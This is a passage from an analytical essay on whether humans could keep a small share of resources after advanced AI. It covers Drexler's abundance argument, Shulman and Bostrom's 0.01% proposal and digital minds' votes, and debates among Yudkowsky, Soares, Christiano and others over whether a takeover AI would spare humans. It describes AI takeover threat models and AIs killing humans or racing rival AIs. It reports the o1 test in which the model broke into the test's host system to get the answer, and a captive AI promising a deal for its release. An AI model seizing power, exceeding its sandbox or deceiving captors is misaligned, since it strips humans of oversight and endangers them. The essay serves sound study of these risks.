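After thousandfold growth, a risk of about 1 in 2,250 is enough to make sharing the better choice for a party whose wants saturate this quickly. A party with linear values would accept a 44% risk, and further growth would hardly change that. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest for ordinary human wants and weakest for the hedonist in Bostrom's story.

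The result also depends on what the loser keeps. If conflict left A with a tenth of its original holding, the thresholds for log utility would fall to 18% with 1.5-fold growth and 6% with thousandfold growth. But if the economy grows anyway and the loser ends up with 10% of the larger total, the grab pays at any risk below 27%, whether growth is 1.5-fold or thousandfold. Abundance deters A only if fighting would forfeit it, which is plausible for a nuclear war but less so for a quick seizure of power.

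B must also be willing to fight, and growth makes it less willing. With 1.5-fold growth, B would be better off fighting than accepting a 10% share, even if the best it could hope for was its original half. With thousandfold growth, a 10% share is worth 5.30 to B, against 6.91 for an equal one. If B would lose all the growth by losing the fight, it should fight for equality only if it has more than about a 77% chance of getting it. A could predict this and take 90% at little risk. People do sometimes punish unfair treatment even when doing so harms them greatly, and a known habit of doing so might deter A, but that is a different argument from the one about abundance.

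At 3.5% a year, which Drexler gives as the usual rate of world growth, a 50% increase takes about 12 years and a thousandfold increase about 200. A government that looked only one 50% step ahead would face about seventeen such decisions on the way, each with the weak deterrent in the table's first row. Drexler says his argument needs decision-makers to face what amounts to a single choice about the whole expansion, and to understand it in advance. Much of the talk is therefore about persuasion. He wanted researchers and unofficial diplomats to draft agreements that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor could all accept. Governments would then have a tested alternative to fighting over, for example, the South China Sea when AI made the usual assumptions untenable.

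A reserved share is an easier case than an equal division because there is so little to take. Suppose humans hold 0.01% of everything, other parties hold the rest, and the total grows a thousandfold. Taking the human share would raise the others' log utility by 0.0001 and put at risk the 6.91 they would gain from growth. Any risk of failure above about 1 in 69,000 would make it a bad idea, as would a risk above 1 in 10,000 even if their values were linear. A modest chance that a third party would intervene could create such a risk without a world war. Humans with 0.01% of the resources might be unable to create even that much risk by themselves.

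### Status, power and safety

If A cares only about the ratio between its holding and B's, it values equal shares of a total that has grown a thousandfold no more than equal shares of the original unit. It would lose nothing from a conflict that put it back where it began, so it would always try to seize more.

Drexler's answer was to leave people's relative positions unchanged. Growth could end poverty while the billionaires stayed on top and built starships, and the poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. This should satisfy those who want to keep their position, and it may console those below them. But it can't satisfy two parties who both want to be first, and in the essay Drexler claimed only that abundance would soften rivalry over status "to some degree".

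He was more worried about the desire for power over others. He called it problematic and did not claim that abundance would cure it. A ruler who wants obedience gains nothing from subjects who are rich enough to ignore him. Such a ruler might accept a smaller economy in order to control it, and growth would give him a reason to act early.

Even parties with modest wants may keep accumulating resources for safety. If A has nine times B's resources, it may be able to build nine times as many weapons. That ratio stays the same if both become a thousand times richer, so B has as much reason to fear A as before. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* quotes a related point from Bostrom, that a superintelligence might care only about its own galaxy and still keep acquiring resources elsewhere as safeguards. Each addition would protect it less than the last,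 but acquiring more would also keep getting easier, so it might never stop.

Drexler's whole case therefore depends on security. In the talk he observed that people object to others' wealth largely because the wealthy tend to use it at other people's expense. He hoped AI would make it possible to build weapons and other security systems that could only defend. Rivals now arm against each other partly because they can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a pattern known as the security dilemma. Systems that all sides could recognise as purely defensive would give them a way out. In the essay he went further and asserted that one party's resources need not threaten another's security, even if their holdings are very unequal.

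Drexler gave no derivation of this claim and said that the topic needed more investigation. The claim requires a strong form of defence dominance, in which a small holder can defend itself against a much larger one, and growth alone does not make that true. If it is true, B can keep 10%, or humans 0.01%, without threatening anyone with ruin; otherwise, even a share that satisfies every ordinary want will be insecure. Drexler also acknowledged that conflicts over religion, ethnicity and old grievances could continue even if competition for resources disappeared.

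## The 0.01 per cent share and the problem of keeping it, 2020 to 2022

Humans could also lose a reserved share without fighting. If digital minds have rights, familiar rules about welfare payments, voting and having children could transfer the share to them lawfully. Shulman and Bostrom described this danger in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, the 2020 paper in which they proposed reserving 0.01% for humans.

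### Beings with stronger claims than humans

Elsewhere in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined "utility monsters", which gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to them, which Nozick took as an objection to the theory. Shulman and Bostrom think people could build such beings as digital minds. They use the more neutral term "super-beneficiaries" and list nine ways in which a digital mind could qualify as one.

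Some of these, such as speed and low living costs, matter on almost any view of well-being. Others depend on what well-being is. If it is pleasure, a designer may be able to improve on evolution. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much, so natural selection would have favoured extreme pain more than extreme pleasure. If well-being includes friendship and achievement, a mind that never tired could have more of both. Shulman and Bostrom are less confident about minds with superhumanly strong preferences, because there is no agreed scale for comparing the strength of two individuals' preferences. However, their argument requires only one of the nine to work.

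It also depends on digital minds being possible. The median estimate among 67 experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) was a 90% chance that computer systems could in principle have subjective experience.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a list of eleven criticisms on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom count rapid copying as a way to become a super-beneficiary, even though a large population doesn't turn resources into well-being more efficiently just because it is large. The criticism is correct, but a population that vastly outnumbered humans could still outvote them and claim most of the welfare budget, even if each member was no more efficient than a human.

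Humans could avoid the problem by never creating such beings. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that people have a reason not to create posthumans with greater moral claims than their own. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this follows if morality concerns only those who already exist. But they expect most people to reject the strict form of that view, since it would also give people no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and they look for a compromise instead.

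### Testing the 90% figure

They compare three policies:

- (A) Humans get 100% of resources.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* compares three policies: A gives all resources to humans, B gives them all to digital minds that benefit far more from the same resources, and C gives those minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, whose values are linear, C is about 99.99% as good as B. For ordinary humans, the paper says, C may be more than 90% as good as A, "given the astronomical wealth enabled by digital minds". *Questions about and Objections* objects that the paper never explains how the 90% figure follows from that wealth. The reasoning is presumably that extra resources help people less as they get richer.

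Much depends on that presumption. If total resources grow by a factor G and humans, who hold everything today, keep a share s, they will hold sG times what they have now. With a 0.01% share, they end up poorer than today unless G is at least 10,000. Drexler's thousandfold growth would leave them with a tenth of their present holdings.

Now set the value of today's holdings at zero and let utility rise with the logarithm of resources. The value of C as a fraction of A is

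ln(sG) / ln G = 1 + ln s / ln G.

The table compares this with the saturating utility used earlier, 1 − 1/x, where x is the multiple of present holdings.

| Growth in total resources (G) | Human holdings under C, relative to today | C as a fraction of A, log utility | C as a fraction of A, saturating utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | the same | 0% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 10 times | 20% | 90% |
| 1 million | 100 times | 33% | 99% |
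| 1 billion | 100,000 times | 56% | above 99.9% |
| 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10²⁹ times | 88% | almost 100% |
| 10⁴⁰ | 10³⁶ times | 90% | almost 100% |

Growth of 3 × 10³³ corresponds to using all the starlight in Ord's estimate of the endowment. Under log utility, C reaches 90% only with three million times more than that. Under saturating utility, it does so with 100,000-fold growth, which would take about three billionths of the Sun's output. The 90% figure therefore depends mainly on the assumption that human wants have a limit.

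There are reasons to doubt that they always will. *Questions about and Objections* notes that Bostrom, in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", thought a rich civilisation might invent expensive new ways for humans to reach very high well-being. Shulman and Bostrom's account of digital speed suggests one. A person who moved from a brain to a computer could buy faster hardware and fit more years of experience into each calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom expect the gains to be nearly proportional to the cost until the hardware approaches the limits of technology, so up to that point such a person would value resources almost linearly. The 90% figure is more plausible for people who remain biological.

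The calculation also assumes that the supply of things humans need will grow too. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) considers an economy whose growth is mostly virtual while food stays scarce and its price rises. A tiny fraction of total income might then buy only a tiny fraction of the food, and many people might not survive. Reserving farmland, or the whole Earth, would protect humans against this better than reserving a percentage of income.

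At Drexler's usual growth rate of 3.5% a year, resources would take about 270 years to grow 10,000-fold, and a 0.01% share would impoverish humans until then. A sensible version of C would therefore guarantee them at least their present holdings throughout. Human population growth could also use up the gains, since at 1% a year the population would multiply by 10,000 in a little over 900 years.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a revision of an outline published in 2022, repeats the three policies and suggests some minimum levels for humans. Bostrom and Shulman find the case for each level plausible, but weaker as the amount rises. One level is that everyone should have access to a fantastically good life. Another is that everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources, which by Ord's figures is the output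 of 100,000 Suns. For ten billion people this adds up to 0.001%, a tenth of the human share in C. The most generous level would give existing humanity control of a significant fraction, such as 10%. With log utility and the whole endowment in use, a 10% share would be worth 97% of having everything. A total utilitarian would lose a thousand times as much as under C.

### How ordinary rules could use up the share

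Policy C is attractive before the parties know who will be strong or numerous. Shulman and Bostrom think the greater challenge is to stop one side from trampling the other once they do know. By then a strict utilitarian would want to take the humans' share too. Most people are not strict utilitarians, but equal welfare payments, equal votes and freedom to reproduce could produce a similar result.

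Suppose a welfare fund pays a basic income to ten billion humans and a million digital minds. The fund holds a hundred times what the humans need to live on each year, and each digital mind costs a 120th as much to support as a human, as in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration about energy. If the number of digital minds doubles every month and everyone receives an equal payment, the payment will fall below what a human needs after about 20 months.

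*Questions about and Objections* replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Disabled people often receive benefits that others don't, and few people consider this unfair. Humans could likewise receive more because they cost more to keep alive. This is a good answer to the charge of discrimination, but if the fund paid everybody exactly what they needed, it would still run out, after about 27 months instead of 20.

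If digital minds could vote, humans would have even less time. Digital minds would have a two-thirds majority once they outnumbered humans two to one, and under many constitutions that would be enough to change the rules on property. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) add in *Artificial Persons* that it may be impossible to count the voters, because an artificial person could split into any number of duplicates before an election and merge them afterwards. They also argue that an AI could qualify as a person without being sentient, if it had a sense of justice and could form and pursue its own idea of a good life. If they are right, a lack of sentience would not be enough reason to deny it a vote.

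Both problems come from rapid reproduction. Copying could also push wages down towards the cost of running a digital mind, so humans would need the payments just as other claims were exhausting the fund. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that keeping a basic income would require privileges for humans, limits on digital reproduction, or some of each. *Propositions* says that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must regulate the creation of such minds or change one person, one vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) favours some rights for digital people, including property rights, but warns that other rights could give them more legitimate power and so make a takeover easier.

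The speed of digital minds would make any settlement harder to maintain. In *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman imagine wars, revolutions and seizures of property continuing at their historical frequency, but on a digital timescale. If a society of minds running a thousand times faster than humans had one upheaval in every century of its own experience, it would have ten in each calendar year, or about 800 over an 80-year human life.

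### A majority designed to protect humans

Shulman and Bostrom propose to solve this by creating a supermajority of digital minds that live well and want to preserve the settlement. Humans would lose any vote that set them against digital minds, but most digital minds would vote to protect humans. The majority would also design later generations to want to preserve the settlement.

The protection lasts only if each generation passes on its commitment to the human share. Suppose each generation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to do so. After a thousand generations, or about 83 years if each lasts a month, the chance that the commitment has survived is about 37%.

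*Propositions* suggests reducing this drift with "treaty bots", AIs designed to enforce permanent treaties, constitutions or laws. Exact copying could preserve their commitment to minority rights without anyone having to recreate it in each new design. But two parties who distrust each other would both have to trust the bot. If they built it together, humans might miss a flaw that a cleverer partner had hidden in it. Humans could instead design the bot themselves and let the cleverer party inspect it. That would work only if humans could build a bot capable of the job, and Bostrom and Shulman expect many such jobs to require at least human-level intelligence.

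### Whether the protection is fair

Shulman and Bostrom test the settlement by asking whether people would accept similar rules for humans in similar circumstances. They suggest two principles, which Bostrom had earlier set out with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of. The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came into existence.

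The substrate principle is weaker than its name suggests. *Questions about and Objections* notes that someone who thinks only biological brains can be conscious could accept the principle and still deny that any digital mind has interests. The principle also would not protect Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's non-sentient persons, because their experience would not match a human's.

Limits on reproduction pass the test fairly easily. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who can produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps by setting quotas or making parents post a bond to cover each child's needs. If people could clone themselves before an election, they might have to share their votes with the clones. It could be fair to apply the same rules to digital minds with the same abilities.

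A larger share for humans is harder to justify. Suppose ten billion humans hold 0.01% of resources and 10²⁰ digital minds hold the rest. Each human then has about a million times as much as each digital mind. The difference in living costs would justify giving each human only about 120 times as much, so most of the gap needs another justification.

Shulman and Bostrom mention several reasons for protecting a human share. One is that people have greater duties to their own communities, but AIs that work as advisers and assistants may belong to a community more fully than humans on the other side of the world. Another is that preserving human property and privilege is a practical compromise that avoids conflict and allows for moral uncertainty. They compare it with protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.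 The Royal Family is the closest comparison because its privileges aren't based on need.

An exact emulation of a human brain would, by the substrate principle, have the same moral status as the original person. A rule that gave only the biological person a claim to the share would make a millionfold difference in wealth depend on what each was made of. This looks like the kind of discrimination the principle was meant to prevent, although equal status does not always require equal treatment. A rule that protected existing owners and their heirs would be easier to defend, because it would also exclude a biological newcomer with no inheritance. But nobody owns the distant galaxies yet, so existing property can't by itself establish a human claim to 0.01% of them. The claim would have to rest on an agreement made before the digital minds existed, so they could not have consented to it.

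In *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman say the principles may need limiting to make a settlement politically feasible. They also say a state might give illegally mass-produced copies less political power than similar minds with a different origin. This would discourage people from manufacturing voters, but it would also punish the copies for something their creator did.

### Making minds that agree

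The supermajority would support the human share because somebody had designed it to. This resembles a move that Nozick barred from his thought experiment, where a creator may not make inhabitants who will most want to live in the world they are given. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge the problem and compare it with shaping children. Parents teach children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object to engineering that respect into children's genes, because it bypasses the child's own mind and will.

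They think digital minds differ in two ways. A programmer has to give the mind some preferences and has no natural default to use, so may reasonably choose ones with good consequences. A digital mind might also avoid the inner conflict that such engineering could cause in a human, especially if its designers added respect for humans with a "light touch" that left it free to pursue its other interests.

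This lighter design avoids much of the argument in *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024). Bales argues that creating minds that want only to serve humans would impair their autonomy, even if they served joyfully and could leave whenever they liked. He accepts that a mind with a wider range of desires could serve humans to some extent and still be autonomous. A mind that spends its life on its own projects and merely leaves a galaxy to humans is much closer to that case.

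The digital minds' commitment to respecting the human share has to last. Bales discusses the philosopher Alfred Mele's theory that creators compel a being if they give it a desire it is practically unable to shed. If the digital minds can shed their respect for the human share, the guarantee is weak, and if they can't, they are under compulsion in Mele's sense. Bales notes that humans may be unable to shed their desires for food and warmth but are still autonomous, so one fixed commitment within a rich mental life might be acceptable. But he also thinks that a being's autonomy suffers if it has its desires because they serve its creator's interests, whatever those desires are, so fixing only one commitment does not fully answer the objection.

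Others disagree about whether designers may do this at all. Petersen's *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007) defends even creating robots that want to work for humans without pay. Schwitzgebel's *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (2025) argues that designers generally should not make persons reliably safe for humans, because persons with proper self-respect may act against others when their own interests warrant it. The supermajority can guarantee the human share only if it is reliable in this way. Pruss (2026) objects to imposing any purpose on a person by design, even the purpose of living freely. If he is right, programmers should not be making persons at all, so it doesn't help to say that they have to choose something.

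Shulman and Bostrom think the settlement would be easier to defend if the digital minds endorsed it. But *Propositions* warns that informed consent may not protect AIs if someone has engineered that consent. The minds' endorsement is therefore weak evidence that the settlement is fair to them, and how well their lives go would be better evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests requiring that sentient digital minds be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say if they want to leave their circumstances. These requirements would reveal bad treatment of the majority if the minds resented the settlement, but not if their designers had removed that resentment.

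### A deal with no way to make it

All of this assumes that humans can choose what digital minds will want. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a response on the forum LessWrong, gives more weight to the possibility that they will fail to do so. It extends the reasoning behind policy C to an AI that cares only about making paperclips, since the split would suit both sides even if the paperclips had no moral value. But according to the response, there is no known way to make that deal and be sure it will hold.

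It also criticises *Propositions* for reasoning about AIs as if they were another group of people. Humans repay favours and compensate one another partly because their ancestors lived among others of similar power, who could retaliate. They have mostly treated weaker animals badly when the animals had something they wanted, and humans could end up in the animals' position. In the discussion below the response, a commenter who was evidently one of the outline's two authors called it "the wreckage of an abandoned book project", but defended it as an attempt to cover a wide range of scenarios. The commenter thought that reasoning from first principles might be as error-prone as reasoning by analogy, but did not explain how humans could secure even 0.01% from an AI that nobody had successfully designed to respect their share.

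## Whether an indifferent AI would leave humans a small share, 2022 to 2025

Some people expect humans to survive even if AIs hold all the power, no settlement binds them, and nobody has managed to make them care about humans. A common argument is that an AI with a whole solar system or galaxy to use would not need Earth.

### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered this in 2024 by working out a price. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, and it would have to leave a gap to keep Earth lit. If Earth has radius R and lies at distance d from the Sun, the share of sunlight that falls on it is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius d:

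πR² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, and the same fraction of that is $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he would never miss it. In Yudkowsky's view, an AI that doesn't care about humans likewise has no reason to give up even a tiny part of its resources for them.

Some readers objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. But he chose the causes he gave to. If he spent $77 each on things picked at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more things than that he could spend $77 on.

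Yudkowsky also thought the size of the solar system hardly matters. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI could therefore keep humans alive with very little, but unless it cared about them it would have no reason to do so, however much it had.

His argument assumes that at least one AI will always want more energy. He wrote that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count that as a failure and build another. He also argued that an AI with a hundred goals would want the whole Sun if just one of them could always benefit from more energy. He cited a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 found that its target had failed to start, got into the system running the test, and obtained the answer from there. The test is good evidence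 that an AI can persist at an assigned task, but weaker evidence of how one would treat a resource as large as the Sun.

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares had given another motive for killing humans in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Humans who have built one superintelligence might build a second, which could threaten the first, and killing them may be easier than watching them forever. Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on the 0.01% proposal, replied in the discussion that watching them would take few resources, because several superintelligent police for every human would use little energy compared with that human's body.

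### What comparative advantage leaves out

Perhaps humans could trade with an AI for the sunlight they need. David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia needs 26 hours without trade and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

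The law compares trading with leaving each other alone. It does not compare trading with taking Sylvania's land. Let v be the value to an AI of whatever humans could sell it, after subtracting what it pays them. Let s be the value of what it could make with their land and sunlight, and c the cost of taking these. Trading is better for the AI than ignoring humans whenever v is positive, but it is better than taking their resources only if

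v > s − c.

Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if humans could turn $77 of sunlight into something a superintelligence valued more than what it could make from the same sunlight. After cars arrived, many horses could still do useful work, but that work was worth less than the hay they ate. Ana was in the same position when she added 1 unit a year but needed 10 to live.

Since s is so small, though, even a modest c would protect humans, and later writers have looked to property law to provide it.

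### How much concern would be enough

Yudkowsky's conclusion follows if an AI is completely indifferent to humans. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, thinks an AI may well care about them at least a little. Commenting on Soares's essay, he estimated that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year. He wrote that humanity would readily spend more than that on many things it barely cares about, including respect for gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. An AI that cared even that little about humans might therefore let them live.

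For an AI, the main disadvantage of sparing humans would be delay. It would give up sunlight only after it had built collectors around the Sun, and by then it would have abundant resources. Much earlier, it would want to turn Earth into an industrial base as fast as possible, which would destroy the human habitat unless it slowed down or built elsewhere. Christiano guessed that sparing humans would delay it by closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), put the delay at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year.

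Ord's figures allow these losses to be compared, since each year of delay puts about one in every 5 billion reachable galaxies out of reach. The last row of the table also includes a 0.1% chance, chosen purely for illustration, that a rival overthrows the AI in each year the AI holds back.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the cosmic endowment |
|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| One month of expansion | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
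| One year of expansion | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One month of expansion, with the risk of a rival | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |

An AI that can reach other galaxies would lose less by giving up Earth's sunlight than by delaying its expansion by a trillionth of a second. The expected loss from a rival is about five million times the loss of galaxies from a month's delay. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised the danger of a rival in the discussion of David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), an essay about bargaining with such AIs. He pointed out that someone could build a hostile AI during an extra year spent preserving Earth.

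Christiano thought that conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. A head start of a few days could win one AI a much larger share of resources, though AIs as a group would gain almost nothing from it. Greenblatt added that an AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, or might never act on such a tiny priority, just as human organisations rarely act on theirs. And if killing many people would make a takeover more likely to succeed, an AI that gave humans only a billionth of its concern would still kill them.

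An AI that cared only slightly about humans could also choose the kind of survival that uses the fewest resources. Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of all resources. Keeping people in a shelter while industry boiled the oceans would take less, and scanning their brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth. Many people would not consider the software version survival.

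### Concern for humans, or for something like them

Christiano cites humans as evidence that AIs might care about what weaker creatures want. Humans are the only minds this intelligent so far, and he thinks they would devote well over a millionth of their resources to those wants. He sees no good reason to be confident that AIs would care a million times less. He also expects an AI to have a mixture of goals, as people do, and the more goals in the mixture, the more likely it is that kindness makes up at least a trillionth of it.

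Yudkowsky had attributed human kindness to a series of accidents, such as needing to trade favours and using empathy to predict other people. He thought machine learning would not repeat them. Christiano replied that if so many separate things made humans kinder, other minds would probably have their own reasons to be kind. For instance, AIs learn by imitating people, and their training rewards them for appearing kind. He conceded that enough training on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

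Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They expect at least one reader of its parable about aliens and nests to carry forty-one stones indoors, just to show how varied human values are. But they suspect that people's readiness to care about any idea they come across is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and a tribal past.

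Soares's better objection is that an AI could care about humans in the wrong way. It might grant every human's wishes literally, so that only people who chose their wishes very carefully would survive. It might also prefer improved humans to the existing ones. Soares said that he might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. Even if keeping humans alive took very few resources, an AI could use those resources for something it liked better. Christiano replies that people care a little about actual cows getting what those cows want, and not only about having pleasing cow-shaped objects around. It is much harder to judge whether an AI would share that kind of concern than whether it would have some interest in humans.

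Soares finds it plausible that an AI that didn't care about humans would still store scans of their brains in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy them. The aliens might then give the people a pleasant home or put them in a zoo. He counts this as humanity dying and then depending on the aliens' kindness. Shulman thought an AI might also spare humans because it was unsure how other powerful beings would respond if it killed them.

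Greenblatt gave an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either its own or somebody else's, and about a 70% chance that this motive would be enough. After also allowing for deaths during the takeover and for AIs that actively want to harm people, he expected about half of all people to die and put the chance of extinction at 25%. A reader who found the structure of the argument reasonable gave only a 10% to 15% chance that an AI would care even slightly. That estimate included only 1% for concern acquired in training, because developers who could instil genuine concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover. All these numbers are guesses, and they differ widely mostly because nobody knows how an AI would come to care about anything.

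### A bargain with the worlds where humans won

The outside buyers could be other humans. Suppose that, before anyone builds a superintelligence, humans have a probability p of keeping control of it. In the worlds where they succeed, they will have far more than they need, and could promise some of it to AIs that would spare humans in the worlds where humans lose. The two sides can't communicate, so each must act on a prediction of what the other would do. Decision theorists call this acausal trade. An AI has reason to take part only if it cares what happens in the worlds humans control, or can't be sure which kind of world it is in.

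Matolcsi describes a version that relies on the second possibility. In it, humans who have won simulate many civilisations on the verge of building AI, in enough detail to fool an AI that has only just seized power. To pass the test, the AI must commit itself to leaving humans free on Earth for at least a billion years, and must do so before it becomes clever enough to check whether its world is real. If it passes, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, they give it at most a server to run on.

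An AI that seizes power in an unsimulated world can't tell that it isn't being tested. If it assigns probability q to being tested, sparing Earth gains it an average of 10q planets and gives up an average of 1 − q. It should therefore spare Earth if q is above one in eleven.

Commenters pointed out that an AI could create simulations of its own in which AIs that kill humans get what they want, and could probably afford more of them. But the bargain doesn't depend on counting simulations. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible across all worlds. It gives up an amount y where AIs win and receives x where humans win, so it gains if

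p × x > (1 − p) × y.

The next table shows the minimum that the winning humans would have to hand over to compensate for the loss of one planet or a year's delay.

| Chance that humans keep control (p) | Payment for one planet | Payment for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 planets | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the endowment |
| One in a million | a million planets | 0.02% of the endowment |
| 75 coin tosses all landing heads | 4 × 10²² planets | more than the whole endowment |

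In 2022, Soares argued against bargains with AIs. Some people who study decision theory had suggested that a superintelligence would leave humans a few stars out of a general spirit of cooperation. He replied that it would cooperate only where cooperating got it more of what it wanted. If a captive AI promises humans half the universe in return for its release, it gains by keeping the promise only if they would have refused to release an AI that planned to break it. Humans who can't read its mind can only guess whether it will keep its promise, so they would release an AI that planned to break it just as readily. If they could read its mind well enough to check, they could probably build a safe AI and would not need the bargain.

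He also dismissed the idea that humans could compensate the AI with part of what it gave them. An AI that handed over half the universe and got 1% back would have 51% when it could have had everything. He didn't think humans could threaten it into sparing them either, because an agent that gives in to threats will receive more of them.

Matolcsi's version avoids these objections. The resources offered to the AI come from worlds where humans made AI safe by other means, and they are a reward, given in exchange for one planet instead of half the universe. Soares's doubt that enough of those worlds exist still applies. Someone who gives humans a 20% chance might mean that a fifth of the possible futures starting from today go well. But they might instead be 20% sure that the problem is easy, in which case nearly all of those futures go well, and otherwise nearly all of them fail. If the problem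 is hard, today's people might succeed only in futures with extraordinary luck. Soares suggested that if success took as much luck as calling 75 coin tosses correctly, the successful futures could not secure even a single star for the failed ones.

Matolcsi replied that the worlds offering resources to save humans don't have to branch off from today. Branches from a century or two ago would include civilisations with different people and perhaps better institutions, and many of these might succeed. Soares agreed that the odds of success improve with earlier branches, but argued that the successful civilisations would have far more failed worlds to rescue and less attachment to the people in this one.

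The two then began drafting the terms of a bet, and while they did so Matolcsi persuaded Soares that the rescuers would not need to know exactly which worlds had failed. Soares also conceded that the share of rescuers acting on such a bargain was not vanishingly small. He still thought the bargain was much like being sold to aliens, and more likely to lead to a strange future than a nice one. They still disagree mainly about how often civilisations that would care about humans keep control of their AI. These civilisations would have enough resources to save everyone else's planets if they succeed even once in a million tries, but not if nearly all their failures have the same cause.

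Even if there were many winners, they might decide not to hand over what they had promised. Matolcsi worries that once he and his friends were safe, he would no longer think ten planets for one was a good deal, so he wants to commit himself now. One commenter replied that people can't do anything today that would bind their future selves. Bostrom's programmer faced the same problem in promising a galaxy.

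The bargain also creates no extra resources for humans. As Habryka stressed, it moves them from worlds where humans win to worlds where humans lose, at a poor exchange rate. Matolcsi accepts that a total utilitarian should refuse it. It works like insurance, which appeals to people who would mind losing their only planet much more than giving up ten planets out of billions.

### Surviving on a sliver

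If an AI's slight concern for humans or an acausal bargain saved them, they might keep one planet or one star. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), a LessWrong essay, presents this as a likely outcome and a terrible loss. Life within the human share could still be very good. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people benefit from exploiting them, but AIs that had no use for humans would have no reason to exploit them. A superintelligence would need very little of its resources to provide humans with excellent technology.

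Technology can't create more matter, so humans confined to a tiny part of one galaxy could never grow into minds as powerful as those in charge. Long after the last stars had burned out, humans could live only as long as their remaining energy lasted. They could never get more, because AIs would already own the rest.

The essay argues that humanity should wait before building such AIs, and it treats 1,000 years as a short wait. By Ord's figures, waiting that long would lose about a five-millionth of the reachable galaxies, whereas a takeover that left humans the whole Milky Way would leave them only one galaxy out of billions. For anyone with linear values, waiting is clearly better. But people alive today would not live to see the result unless medicine or cryonics (freezing bodies for later revival) could save them.

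Most people might be satisfied without other galaxies. In the discussion of Soares's essay, Shulman argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the resources of the reachable universe. Greenblatt doubted that people would typically find it extremely bad if humans ended up with only the solar system. Habryka disagreed, because he thinks nearly everyone regards the loss of humanity's future as vastly worse than the deaths of a few billion people. Soares expects that people who say otherwise would change their minds on reflection.

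The strength of this reply depends on the size of the share. The logarithmic scale used earlier gives the Milky Way a score of 73 out of 100, the Sun's full output 40, and the sunlight that falls on Earth only 12. Under the saturating utility, Earth's sunlight alone provides more than 99.9% of the value of having everything. Staying on Earth could therefore cause almost no loss to someone who wants a long, comfortable life among friends, but people whose ambitions keep growing, even slowly, would lose most of what the future could have offered them.

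Both would depend on the AIs' continued goodwill. One reader of the essay called the outcome a fragile equilibrium, since AIs that valued humans slightly less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share power with them. The essay's answer is that AIs able to keep their values from drifting would also keep their slight concern for humans. If they failed, humans would have no way to keep even one planet.

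## Property law as protection for the human share, 2024 to 2026

A powerful AI has reason to leave humans' land alone if it would gain more from trading with them than its net gain from taking the land. Since 2024, several writers have argued that the law could make trade the better option for AIs by letting them own property too.

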